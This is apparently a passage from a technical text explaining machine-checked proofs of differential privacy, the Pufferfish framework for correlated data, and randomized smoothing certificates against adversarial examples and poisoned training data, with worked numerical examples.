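In an ordinary programming language, a type might record that n is a whole number, so the compiler can reject a program that treats n as text. In Fuzz, a language for private queries, types also record sensitivity. A function is c-sensitive if inputs a distance d apart give outputs at most c · d apart. Chaining two functions multiplies their sensitivities.

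Line 1 is 1-sensitive, because changing one patient's record changes the list of matches by at most one record. Line 2 is also 1-sensitive, so n can change by at most 1 × 1 = 1. Adding Laplace noise with b = 1/ε to a number of sensitivity s gives a privacy loss of at most s · ε, so the privacy loss from line 3 is at most ε. Line 4 is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. If the programmer had written 2n instead of n in line 3, the type checker would have computed a sensitivity of 2 and a maximum privacy loss of 2ε.

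The type checker does the arithmetic, so the programmer doesn't have to write a proof. DFuzz, a 2013 extension of the Fuzz language, allows types to depend on values such as k, the number of passes through a loop, so the checker can bound a program's privacy loss by kε even when k isn't fixed in advance.

Automation limits what the types can express. A checker that uses only the composition rules would count a privacy loss for every comparison in the sparse vector technique, including those that cause none. Most type systems for privacy also cannot handle programs that change stored values as they run, according to Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic (Extended Version)*.

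The types also describe exact arithmetic. Fuzz was one of four systems that Mironov found vulnerable, because its type checker trusted the noise generator without checking it. He also gives a floating-point sum in which raising one input by 1 changes the total by 129. The sum starts at about a billion and subtracts a tiny amount a billion times. When the starting value is 1 larger, rounding cancels every subtraction.

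### Pairing two runs

Relational program logics can handle more algorithms, but people have to write the proofs. CertiPriv, a 2012 system, introduced the logic apRHL inside the Rocq proof assistant (then called Coq), which checks proofs written in a formal language. A statement in such a logic specifies how the inputs of two runs are related, how their results are related, and how much the proof adds to ε.

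When both runs draw noise, the prover chooses how to pair their outcomes. This pairing is an approximate coupling. Suppose the runs add whole-number Laplace noise with parameter ε to the numbers m and m′. In Haselwarter and colleagues' version of the rule, the prover may assume that the second result equals the first plus k, for any whole number k, at a charge of

|k + m − m′| · ε.

For the noisy count, let m = 41 and m′ = 40. With k = 0, the prover pays ε and may assume that both runs produce the same number, say 43. This is legitimate because the first run's probability of producing 43 is at most e^ε times the second run's. With k = −1 the charge is zero, since both runs can draw the same noise, but the results then differ by 1. The proof needs equal results, so it uses k = 0:

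| Line | First run | Second run | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. matches | 41 records | 40 records | 0 |
| 2. n | 41 | 40 | 0 |
| 3. r | 43 | 43 | ε |
| 4. published figure | 43 | 43 | 0 |

A general theorem then shows that a program is ε-differentially private if two runs on any neighbouring inputs end with equal results for a total charge of at most ε. The charges of successive noisy steps add up. After each such step both runs hold the same value, so the next query is the same in both, even if the program chooses it based on earlier answers.

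*Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) turns a randomised program into an ordinary one that simulates two runs of the original, so the person writing the proof no longer has to reason about probabilities. Yavuz (2026), in *Verifying Differential Privacy in TLA+ via Self-Products*, explains that each noise step in the new program picks an arbitrary value, gives it to both runs, and adds ε times the gap between their inputs to a counter. A standard verification tool then has to show that the outputs agree and that the counter stays within the claimed total.

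### A checked proof of the sparse vector technique

Early tools relied on the composition theorem, which cannot be used to show that "below" answers add no privacy loss. *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (2016) extended apRHL to algorithms that give such answers. Haselwarter and colleagues' proof for a version that stops at the first "above" shows how the pairing works.

The threshold noise has parameter ε/2. Both runs start from the same threshold, and the prover chooses k = 1, which costs ε/2 and makes the second run's noisy threshold exactly 1 higher. The noise on each count has parameter ε/4, and the true counts differ by at most 1 between the runs. There are two cases:

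- If the first run answers "below", the prover pairs equal noise at no charge. The second run's noisy count is at most 1 higher and its threshold is exactly 1 higher, so it also answers "below".
- If the first run answers "above", the prover chooses k = 1, so the second run's noisy count is exactly 1 higher and it also answers "above". Since |1 + m − m′| is at most 2, this costs at most 2 · ε/4 = ε/2.

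The algorithm stops after one "above", so the total privacy loss is ε. The broken versions fail at identifiable points in this proof. If the counts have no noise, the prover has nothing to pair in the "above" case. A version with no stopping rule can return "above" any number of times, and each one adds ε/2, so the total has no limit.

The pairing in the proof depends on the outcome, and Haselwarter and colleagues had to prove a new composition theorem to justify this. Their system, Clutch-DP, uses separation logic, which was designed for programs that change memory. In this logic, only one part of a program can own a memory location at a time. Clutch-DP treats ε the same way, as credits that a proof can split but not copy.

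This allows proofs about realistic library code, such as a privacy filter, which blocks queries once the remaining ε is too small, or a cache, which stores noisy answers and repeats them without using more ε. Haselwarter and colleagues report that no earlier system could verify an implementation of a privacy filter. OpenDP, a widely used privacy library, has a review board that checks written proofs by hand.

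### Searching for proofs and counterexamples

Other tools try to find the proof automatically. LightDP (2017) was an early example, and its successor, ShadowDP, needs only a little input from the programmer. For the sparse vector technique, *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) reports that the programmer supplies two short annotations and a loop invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop.

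*CheckDP* (2020) searches for both a proof and a counterexample. If it finds two neighbouring inputs whose runs it cannot align, it passes them to an exact probability calculator, which can prove that the claimed ε is false. StatDP, the tool in *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018), instead runs a program many times and applies statistical tests, much as an auditor does. Its developers tested it on a correct sparse vector program and the main incorrect variants.

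No tool can decide for every program whether it is differentially private. *SuperDP* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and Źikelić, 2026) therefore concentrates on proving that a program is not private. Its tool looks for two neighbouring inputs and a non-negative score for each output, such that the average score on one input is more than e^ε times the average on the other. Finding them proves that some event violates the ε-bound. If every event satisfied the bound, the average scores would too, because they are weighted sums of event probabilities with non-negative weights.

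In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, Laplace noise with a true ε of 1 is added to the numbers 1.5 and 2.5. A polynomial score of the results averages about 22,093 for one number and 54,402 for the other. The ratio of these averages is 2.46, which refutes any claimed ε below 0.90. Claims between 0.90 and 1 are also false, but this score cannot refute them. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that their method will find a refutation under certain conditions, a guarantee that CheckDP lacks.

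### Checking the noise as well

Most of these tools assume a perfect source of Laplace noise, the assumption that Mironov's attack exploited. SampCert, which de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) present in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, removes much of that assumption. It consists of over 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, another proof assistant, and covers composition, several private queries and the noise itself.

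One of its noise programs repeats a trial that succeeds with probability e^(−ε) until the trial fails, then counts the successes and attaches a random sign. It starts again if it gets "minus zero", because zero would otherwise come up twice as often as it should. All calculations use exact fractions. De Medeiros and colleagues prove that the results follow the whole-number Laplace distribution exactly. To prove that a noisy count is private, they then need only show that the count has sensitivity 1 and apply the theorem about noise. Their privacy proof for a whole histogram takes fewer than 50 lines.

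SampCert also includes a second verified noise program, which is faster when b is large. Because both programs sample from exactly the same distribution, SampCert can switch between them for speed without affecting the privacy proofs.

Each kind of tool leaves something to trust:

| Tool | What it checks | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzz | Sensitivity and total ε of programs in its own language | Type rules, arithmetic, noise generator |
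| apRHL | Proofs about algorithms | Noise generator, translation into running code |
| CheckDP | One algorithm at a time | The checker and its solvers, noise generator |
| Clutch-DP | Library code with memory and interactive queries | Noise generator, translation into running code, timing |
| SampCert | Privacy theory, queries and noise | Compiler, source of random bytes, timing |

SampCert's trusted code includes 57 lines of C++, some of which read random bytes from the operating system. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's noise programs in its products, but not its verified queries. It translates the noise programs from Lean into Python through a third language, so users must also trust those translations. The gap between the proofs and the code that runs is wider for Clutch-DP, whose proofs are about programs in a small model language. The example programs released with *Modular Verification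 of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic* have no formal connection to the paper's proofs.

These proofs cover the published output but not the time taken to compute it, which can also reveal private data. Mironov describes queries that run very slowly if a particular record is present, so the delay reveals whether it is there. Fuzz prevents this by fixing the running time of basic operations. Jin and colleagues demonstrated timing attacks on programs that generate noise. SampCert's repeated trials take longer when the noise is large, so someone who could time them precisely might estimate the noise and subtract it. De Medeiros and colleagues leave timing to future work.

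None of these proofs covers how the data were prepared. SampCert represents a database as a list of records, so it cannot detect when a hospital has entered the same patient many times.

### What a proof checker needs

To verify another property in this way, researchers would need to state it in terms of a program's inputs, variables and outputs. They would also need to find a rule for each kind of program step, so that a proof about the whole program could follow the structure of the code. Researchers can state individual fairness in these terms, but such rules are harder to find because it does not compose.

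DP-SGD meets both requirements even though nobody can interpret the weights it produces. Its training loop is short, and the proof depends only on each pass limiting every record's influence and adding enough noise. A program that runs the finished network is also short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition. Rules for those operations can bound how much changing one pixel can change the output. But no variable in the program records whether a sentence is true, so proving honesty would first require someone to express it as a condition on inputs and outputs.

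## Changing what the definition protects

A machine-checked proof can establish that one record barely affects a program's output, but a data holder may want to hide something else, such as a company's total sales. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's *Pufferfish* offers a general framework for writing privacy definitions suited to what the data holder wants to hide.

### Secrets, pairs and beliefs

A designer who uses Pufferfish makes three choices:

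- Secrets: statements about the data that could do harm if someone learned whether they were true, such as "Bob has cancer".
- Pairs: two secrets that cannot both be true and that an attacker should be unable to tell apart.
- Distributions: the probability distributions that might plausibly have produced the data. Each represents the beliefs of one possible attacker.

An algorithm M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every chosen pair (s₁, s₂), every chosen distribution θ that gives both secrets some probability, and every output ω,

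Pr[M(X) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) = ω | s₂, θ],

and the same holds with the secrets swapped. Here X is the dataset, which is now random. The probabilities combine the algorithm's coin flips with the attacker's uncertainty about the data, whereas differential privacy uses only the coin flips.

By Bayes' rule, this inequality limits how far an output can shift an attacker's odds between s₁ and s₂. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who thought s₁ three times as likely as s₂ will think it between 2.7 and 3.3 times as likely after seeing the output.

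The designer can control precisely what is hidden by choosing which secrets to pair. Pairing "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" hides which disease he has. If the designer leaves out the pair "Bob is healthy" and "Bob is not healthy", a release may still reveal that he is ill. For a salary, the designer can pair each range of £20,000 with the next one up, which hides the figure to within about £10,000. *Composition Properties of Inferential Privacy for Time-Series Data* (2017) applies the framework to measurements taken over time, with each pair of secrets consisting of two different values at the same moment.

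For each pair of secrets, the Pufferfish formula averages over the datasets that the attacker considers possible, instead of requiring similar outputs for every pair of datasets in which those secrets hold. If the secrets are that Bob is in the dataset and that he isn't, a dataset with Bob might contain no cancer patients and one without him might contain 10,000. No useful count of cancer patients could give similar outputs on both.

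### Recovering differential privacy

To recover differential privacy, the designer pairs "Mary's record is in the data and has this value" with "Mary's record is not in the data", and does the same for every person and every value. The designer then allows every distribution in which people's records are independent. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that the resulting definition is exactly ε-differential privacy.

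If records are independent, everyone else's records have the same distribution whichever of Mary's two secrets is true. For any particular set of other records, differential privacy keeps the two output probabilities within a factor of e^ε, and averaging over the other records preserves that bound. The converse holds because the Pufferfish inequality for an attacker who is certain of everyone else's records compares two neighbouring datasets.

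The equivalence fails if the designer adds any distribution in which records depend on each other. Some ε-differentially private algorithms then shift an attacker's odds by a factor of more than e^ε.

*Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) gives another way to recover differential privacy. The secrets are whole datasets, the pairs are neighbouring datasets, and the designer allows every distribution. This version doesn't require records to be independent, because once a secret specifies the whole dataset, only the algorithm's coin flips are random. The same inequality therefore protects facts about Mary if records are independent, and hides the difference between two neighbouring datasets in either case.

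### No free lunch

In 2011 Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved a "no-free-lunch" theorem, which shows that no useful release can protect facts about Mary against every attacker, regardless of what the attacker already believes.

The proof starts with any two different datasets, which must differ in at least one person's record. Suppose Mary is infected in one and healthy in the other. If the designer allows every distribution, an attacker may believe that each of these two datasets has probability one half and all others have probability zero. This attacker learns Mary's status as soon as they learn which dataset is real, so the definition requires the algorithm to produce nearly the same outputs on both.

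The theorem holds for any two datasets, including one where nobody is infected and one where everybody is. A release that lets people distinguish those two must reveal somebody's status to some attacker. A 2012 lecture at Duke University summarised the theorem as saying that no one can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the attacker knows. Dwork's earlier impossibility argument needed a helper to leak the secret, but this theorem only needs an attacker with an unusual belief.

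### Fifty relatives

Much more ordinary beliefs can also cause trouble. Suppose Mary belongs to a family of 50 who live so closely together that either all of them have an infection or none do. A health office publishes the number of infected people in the town, adding Laplace noise with ε = 0.1, which has an average size of 10. An attacker knows that 200 people outside the family are infected, so the true count is either 200 or 250.

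If the published figure is 252, its density is proportional to e^(−2/10) when the family is infected and e^(−52/10) when it is not, a ratio of e^5, or about 148. An attacker who initially gave Mary a 1% chance of being infected should raise it to 60%. If her status had been independent of everyone else's, the chance could have risen only to about 1.1% under the same ε. An attacker who guesses "infected" whenever the figure is above 225, and "not infected" otherwise, will be right about 96% of the time.

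As with the household in the coin survey, withdrawing one record barely helps. Without Mary's, the ratio can still reach e^4.9, or about 134.

An attacker who already knows more can learn less from a release. Someone who knows that Mary's relatives are infected can work out her status without the release, so they learn nothing about her from it. The attacker who learns the most knows about the rest of the town but not about her family.

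Earlier publications can also make records depend on each other. Kifer and Machanavajjhala describe a histogram for which the exact sum of each pair of adjacent bars is already public. Anyone who knows one bar can use these sums to calculate all the others. If the data holder then publishes 100 noisy bars, each one gives a separate estimate of the first bar, and averaging the estimates reduces the noise tenfold. Some census offices face this problem because the law requires them to publish certain figures exactly.

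### A promise about taking part

Some researchers conclude from such cases that differential privacy assumes independent records, or an attacker who already knows all but one of them. The inventors of differential privacy and others reply that it assumes neither. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) argue that the two sides agree on the mathematics but mean different things by a change in someone's record.

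Their example is a survey about a genetic disease that includes Ada and her son Byron. Someone who observes that Ada's record is positive also learns something about Byron's, so if we compare the outputs when her record happens to be positive with those when it is negative, we pick up the effect of both records. But if a clerk changes Ada's record just before the algorithm runs, Byron's stays the same, so any change in the output comes from hers alone.

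Statisticians call the clerk's change an intervention and write it as do(D = d), where D is Ada's entry and d the value it receives. For an output O, the bound becomes

Pr[O = o | do(D = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(D = d′)].

Tschantz and colleagues prove that an algorithm is ε-differentially private exactly when this condition holds for every person, every two values, every output and every population from which the data might come. The proof does not require records to be independent. Checking only the real population would be too weak, because an algorithm could violate differential privacy only when two people both have a value that never occurs in that population, and changing one entry at a time would never reveal the violation.

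The bound limits the effect of changing Ada's entry in the survey, not the effect of changing her genes. Changing her genes would also have changed Byron's, so both entries could differ, and the probability of a given output could change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Medical researchers use the same kind of ratio of probabilities, called relative risk, to measure the effect of a treatment.

This causal promise gives Ada what she needs to decide whether to fill in the survey. Kifer and Machanavajjhala accept that differential privacy often suits people whose only choice is whether to withdraw their own record. But Mary's family might want to withdraw together, and a health office deciding whether to publish at all needs to know what readers will infer. The guarantee is misleading if people take it to mean that nobody can learn their infection status from the release.

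Kifer and Machanavajjhala's hardest case is an oral exam that students take in order of their ID numbers. Suppose there are 500 students and the school publishes a noisy count of those who have finished, with ε = 0.1. If the published count is 30, student 500 is almost certainly still waiting. Changing only that student's entry would produce a dataset that could never occur, because the last student would have finished while hundreds of earlier ones were still waiting. The causal bound still holds, but it is a poor guide to what the count reveals. No informative count can hide every student's status here, and the school could satisfy differential privacy without discovering this.

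The objection has a limit, though, because a definition that blocked every inference from related records would rule out the smoking study in Dwork's parable. An attacker who is unsure how often smokers get cancer must treat smokers' records as related too, since each one is evidence about the rate and so about the next smoker. Somebody has to decide which inferences to allow, and I think the main advantage of Pufferfish is that it makes the designer write that decision down.

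### Adding noise for related records

The ordinary Laplace algorithm sets its noise by the most that one record can change the answer while the others stay fixed. This is too little for Mary's family, whose records change together. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) introduced a general solution, the Wasserstein mechanism, which works in three steps:

1. For each pair of secrets and each assumed distribution, calculate how the true answer is distributed under either secret.
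2. Find the best way to turn one of these distributions into the other by moving probability along the number line, so that the farthest move is as short as possible. The length of that move is the ∞-Wasserstein distance.
3. Let W be the largest such distance over all pairs and distributions, and add Laplace noise with b = W/ε.

Suppose Mary is one of four people who may catch flu from each other, and the number of people with flu has these probabilities:

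| Number with flu | If Mary is well | If Mary has flu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 |

To turn the middle column into the right-hand one, the 0.2 probability at zero has to move to higher values. The right-hand column has only 0.075 at 1, so some of it must move to 2. None of the remaining probability has to move farther than 2, so W = 2 and the noise has an average size of 2/ε. Group privacy for all four people would require 4/ε.

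The method works because the rearrangement matches each possible count under one secret with a count at most W away under the other. At that distance, the two noise densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, and averaging over the matches preserves the bound. If records are independent, Mary's flu changes the count by exactly 1, so W = 1 and the method reduces to the ordinary Laplace algorithm. For her family of 50, W is 50 and the average noise at ε = 0.1 is 500, at least twice the count of 200 or 250.

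The farthest move determines the amount of noise, even when very little probability moves that far. Suppose Mary usually infects nobody but has a one-in-a-million chance of infecting all 49 relatives, who cannot catch the disease in any other way. W is still 50. *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2023) therefore relaxes the definition to bound an average of powers of the probability ratio instead of its maximum, so rare outcomes have less influence. It also extends the method to other kinds of noise and gives a version that averages the distances moved, which can achieve better accuracy at the same level of privacy. *Noise Reduction for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) finds that a method based on the plain average distance adds more noise than it needs to.

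### The cost of a wrong assumption

A small error in the assumed distribution weakens the Pufferfish guarantee by a limited amount. Suppose that, given either secret, the true probability of every dataset is within a factor of e^Δ of the assumed one. Each side of the Pufferfish inequality can then be wrong by at most that factor, so the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2Δ. A large error can leave no meaningful guarantee.

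Designers may still want strong assumptions, because such assumptions can improve accuracy. Kifer and Machanavajjhala give an algorithm for a publisher who assumes a single distribution. When a count is close to what that distribution predicts, the algorithm sometimes publishes the exact number and labels it as exact. They regard a privacy definition based on this assumption as very weak, since it guarantees little protection against attackers with other beliefs. A publisher that sure of the distribution may also have little reason to publish the data instead of the distribution.

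The stronger version, hedging privacy, covers attackers who believe in any distribution of independent records, provided they also give a small weight, such as 0.001, to the publisher's distribution. If the publisher's distribution fits the data far better than the attacker's, that small weight grows until it dominates. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to protect against beliefs that the data make implausible, and with enough records it can still sometimes publish an exact count.

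### How composition fails

Pufferfish guarantees always hold after post-processing, but they can fail completely under composition. In *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) construct an algorithm that leaks nothing about its secret when run once but can reveal the whole dataset when run twice.

Suppose the secret is whether Mary is infected, and the designer assumes a single distribution. The algorithm publishes two complete datasets side by side, with Mary infected in the left one and healthy in the right one. One is real, and the other is a decoy that the algorithm draws at random from the assumed distribution. An attacker who believes in that distribution cannot tell which is real, because this pair is equally likely to appear whether or not Mary is infected. Seeing the pair doesn't change the attacker's odds that Mary is infected, so ε = 0. On a second run,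 the algorithm draws a new decoy. If the left dataset changes and the right one does not, the right one is real, and the attacker now has everyone's records.

Protecting everyone's status does not solve the problem. Suppose three people each have a 50% chance of being infected, independently of each other. On each run, an algorithm tosses a coin to decide which of two facts to publish:

- whether the second person and the third person each have the same status as the first
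- whether the number of infected people is odd.

Knowing only who has the same infection status as the first person, or only whether the number infected is odd, leaves each person's chance of infection at 50%. But if the second person matches the first, the third does not, and the number infected is odd, then only the third person is infected. An attacker needs three runs on average to learn both facts. Bai and colleagues also show that adding other plausible distributions close to the assumed one does not always prevent this kind of privacy failure.

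Differential privacy composes because its guarantee relies only on randomness that the algorithm generates afresh on every run. A Pufferfish guarantee may also rely on the attacker's uncertainty about the data. Such a guarantee may not compose, because the data stay the same between runs and the first output may remove uncertainty that the second run's guarantee relies on.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala identify one case in which composition is safe. If every assumed attacker considers only one dataset possible under each secret, the data add no randomness, and the Pufferfish inequality compares two particular datasets, as differential privacy does. Bai and colleagues prove something close to a converse. They assume that there are finitely many possible datasets and that δ = 0, and they require the epsilons to add up. For each dataset D in which s₁ is true, there must then be a weighted geometric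 average, over datasets in which s₂ is true, such that

Pr[M(D) = ω] ≤ e^ε · (average of Pr[M(D′) = ω])

for every algorithm in the collection and every output. If these extra conditions must also survive post-processing, each average has to reduce to a single dataset D′. What remains is an inequality of the same form as differential privacy. Blanc and colleagues' theorem that definitions with strong composition have differentially private substitutes does not settle this case, because it concerns independent records.

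Bai and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a differentially private algorithm and converting its ε into a Pufferfish guarantee. The designer estimates how many records Mary's status can strongly influence and how much it can change the probabilities of the rest. If her family of 50 affects nobody else, an algorithm with ε = 0.002 gives a Pufferfish guarantee of 0.1 for her infection status. The guarantees of several such algorithms add up, so the designer regains composition. Accuracy does not improve, because the average noise in a count is again 500.

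A designer who tailors the definition has to make assumptions about the world that differential privacy avoids. A proof checker can verify the noise, but not that infections spread in the assumed way. To audit a claim about Mary's infection by experiment, the auditor would have to generate whole datasets from the assumed distribution, with Mary infected in some and healthy in others, rather than just add or remove her record. This could expose a faulty program, but only data about real outbreaks could show whether the assumed distribution was wrong.

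## Randomized smoothing

The definition of differential privacy does not require the records to describe people. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. They wanted to stop small changes to the image from altering a classifier's answer, not to keep the image secret.

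An attacker can often make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a yield sign by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. Most early defences had no proof that they worked, and new attacks soon defeated them.

### From privacy to a certificate

Lecuyer and colleagues' system, PixelDP, adds random noise to the image or to an early layer of the network. Two images are neighbours if the distance between them is at most L. Distance is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel value from black to white gives a distance of 1, as does changing a hundred values by 0.1 each.

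Suppose the noisy classifier is (ε, δ)-differentially private for images within distance L. On the original image it answers "stop" with probability p, and the runner-up, "yield", has probability q. Applying the privacy inequality to each label gives two bounds for any altered image within that distance:

probability of "stop" ≥ (p − δ) / e^ε

probability of "yield" ≤ e^ε · q + δ.

"Stop" therefore remains the most probable label whenever

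p > e^(2ε) · q + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

PixelDP returns the most probable label, so no attack within distance L can change its answer if this condition holds.

PixelDP classifies many noisy copies of the same image to find the most probable label. A privacy analysis would have to add up the privacy loss from every copy, because averaging the copies reveals the image. The certificate doesn't need this accounting because it only requires the probabilities to change slowly as the image changes. Lecuyer and colleagues also point out that δ adds no chance of failure to the certificate. A larger δ only makes the condition harder to meet, so δ need not be tiny.

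For Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, they use the standard formula

σ = L · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ε is at most 1. Take σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. Of all the values of ε and δ that satisfy the condition, ε ≈ 0.94 and δ ≈ 0.069 allow the largest L, which is 0.5 × 0.94 / 2.41, or about 0.195. A δ of that size would be useless for protecting people's records.

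Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the guarantee holds whatever the network does after the noise is added, and the network can be any size. Earlier certified defences had worked only on small networks. Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy network in front of Inception, a ready-made Google classifier for ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius, was 60% at a radius of 0.1. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

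### The largest possible radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, kept the noisy copies but dropped the privacy inequality. They proved that with Gaussian noise the most probable label cannot change within a radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard bell curve has probability p. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. This is more than three times the radius from the privacy bound.

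The proof is based on the classifier that would be easiest for an attacker to fool. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of an image's noisy copies "stop" and the other 10% "yield". The attacker moves the image a short way in some direction, which makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely. The move does the most damage if the copies labelled "yield" are the ones whose probability grows by the largest factor. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests. *UniCR* (2022) states the lemma in the form needed here.

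With Gaussian noise, that factor increases steadily in the direction of the move. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, 1.28σ = 0.64 from the original image, and labels everything beyond it "yield". If the attacker moves the image by 0.64, it sits on the boundary and half its noisy copies fall on each side. Any shorter move leaves "stop" with a majority. Because such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from p and q alone.

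Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, using the best of their noise levels for each radius:

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

More noise makes larger radii possible but also makes images harder to recognise, even for a network trained on noisy images.

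### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Calculate a lower limit on the label's true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

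The second batch must be new for the same reason that an auditor discards the models used to choose a threshold. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

For each image, the chance that unlucky sampling produces a false certificate is at most 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images this way, so they should expect at most one false certificate in every two such experiments. More samples can reduce the risk but take longer, and certifying one ImageNet image already took 110 seconds.

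Everyday predictions use a faster procedure that needs as few as 100 copies, takes 0.15 seconds, and abstains when the vote is close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make it abstain often by pushing the vote towards a tie. The certificate guarantees only that the ideal classifier's label will not change, so the practical classifier may still fail to return a label.

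A developer can also invalidate the certificate by discarding some of the noisy copies before the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an example where the image is a single number, −0.1, and σ = 1. The system keeps only copies below −1, which it labels 0, and copies above 1, which it labels 1. Label 0 wins 57.6% of the remaining votes. Putting that share into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the winning label changes at zero, which is 0.1 away.

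Post-processing does not cover discarding copies, because the share of copies kept depends on the image. Khilji and colleagues repair the certificate by counting discarded copies as votes for neither label. Label 0 then has probability 0.184 and label 1 has 0.136, and the formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1. They also found that labels changed within the radii claimed for a filter that other researchers had released.

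### Looking at an image more than once

Cohen and colleagues' proof covers a single round of noise. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) returned to differential privacy to certify systems that examine an image in several steps, each depending on the last. Privacy researchers already had composition rules for such sequences.

PixelDP's bound was loose because it summarised the noise by one pair of ε and δ. Lyu and colleagues use Gaussian differential privacy, which describes the noise more precisely with a single number, μ. An observer who tries to tell two neighbouring inputs apart can do no better than someone who must tell apart two standard bell curves with centres μ apart. For an attack of size r and noise σ, μ = r/σ. This recovers Cohen and colleagues' radius exactly, and the steps combine by the rule

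μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²).

Two looks with noise of 0.71 each therefore give the same radius as one look with noise of 0.5, even if the system uses the first look to decide how to take the second.

In Lyu and colleagues' method, a small network uses the first look to make a mask that dims all but the important part of the image. The second look is at the masked image. They assume an attacker who can change every pixel value, but each by no more than a fixed amount. Dimming a pixel also shrinks the attacker's change to it, so the second look needs less noise. The mask would not help against an attacker limited by Euclidean distance, who could concentrate the whole change on the pixels that the mask leaves bright.

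In one test, a model had to judge whether the mouth was slightly open in face photographs from the CelebA dataset, which Lyu and colleagues cropped so that the mouth could be almost anywhere. At a noise level of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 45.0% to 79.3% for changes of up to 0.004 per pixel value, about one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. On ImageNet, where the important part of the image is often larger, it rose only from 48.9% to 50.5% for changes of up to 0.001.

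A year later, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The system starts from pure noise and mixes in a little of the original image at each step, along with fresh noise. A privacy filter stops the mixing when the total privacy loss reaches a preset limit, and the classifier receives only the final image.

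The gains were small. With σ = 2, Shpilevskiy and colleagues' system with five votes per copy had a certified accuracy of 32.0% on ImageNet, compared with 26.8% for a standard method that removes the noise in one step. Another existing method, which removes the noise in several steps, reached 31.2%, a difference of only two images because they tested 250. With σ = 1, the standard one-step method did better than their system, by 62.0% to 60.4%. They report certified accuracy only at a radius of zero, so these figures are the share of images labelled correctly without abstaining and do not measure protection against attacks of a given size.

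### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere with a classifier by planting bad records in its training data. Private training limits how much a few planted records can affect the model. To get a certificate, a developer trains many models, each with fresh randomness, and takes their most common answer. The argument is the same as for PixelDP, except that the neighbouring inputs are training sets that differ in a few records. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, trace the idea to 2019 work by Ma and co-authors on a model's overall accuracy, which Liu and co-authors extended to individual predictions in 2023.

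In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training records and later alters the test image, for example by adding a pattern that the model has learned to respond to. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers both changes with one certificate. It treats training and prediction as two randomised algorithms and composes their guarantees numerically, using the smallest valid δ for every ε instead of a single (ε, δ) pair.

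The simplest case needs no private training. A developer splits the training data into 100 parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote on noisy copies of the test image. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90% of the votes are for "stop" before an attacker changes 10 training records. At worst, each record is in a different part and flips a model that always voted "stop". The other 90 models vote "stop" 80/90, or 88.9%, of the time on the original image. This share must stay above 50/90, or 55.6%, to keep an overall majority. By Cohen and colleagues' argument, it does for any change to the image smaller than 0.5 × (1.22 − 0.14), or about 0.54. Without the poisoned records, the radius would be 0.64.

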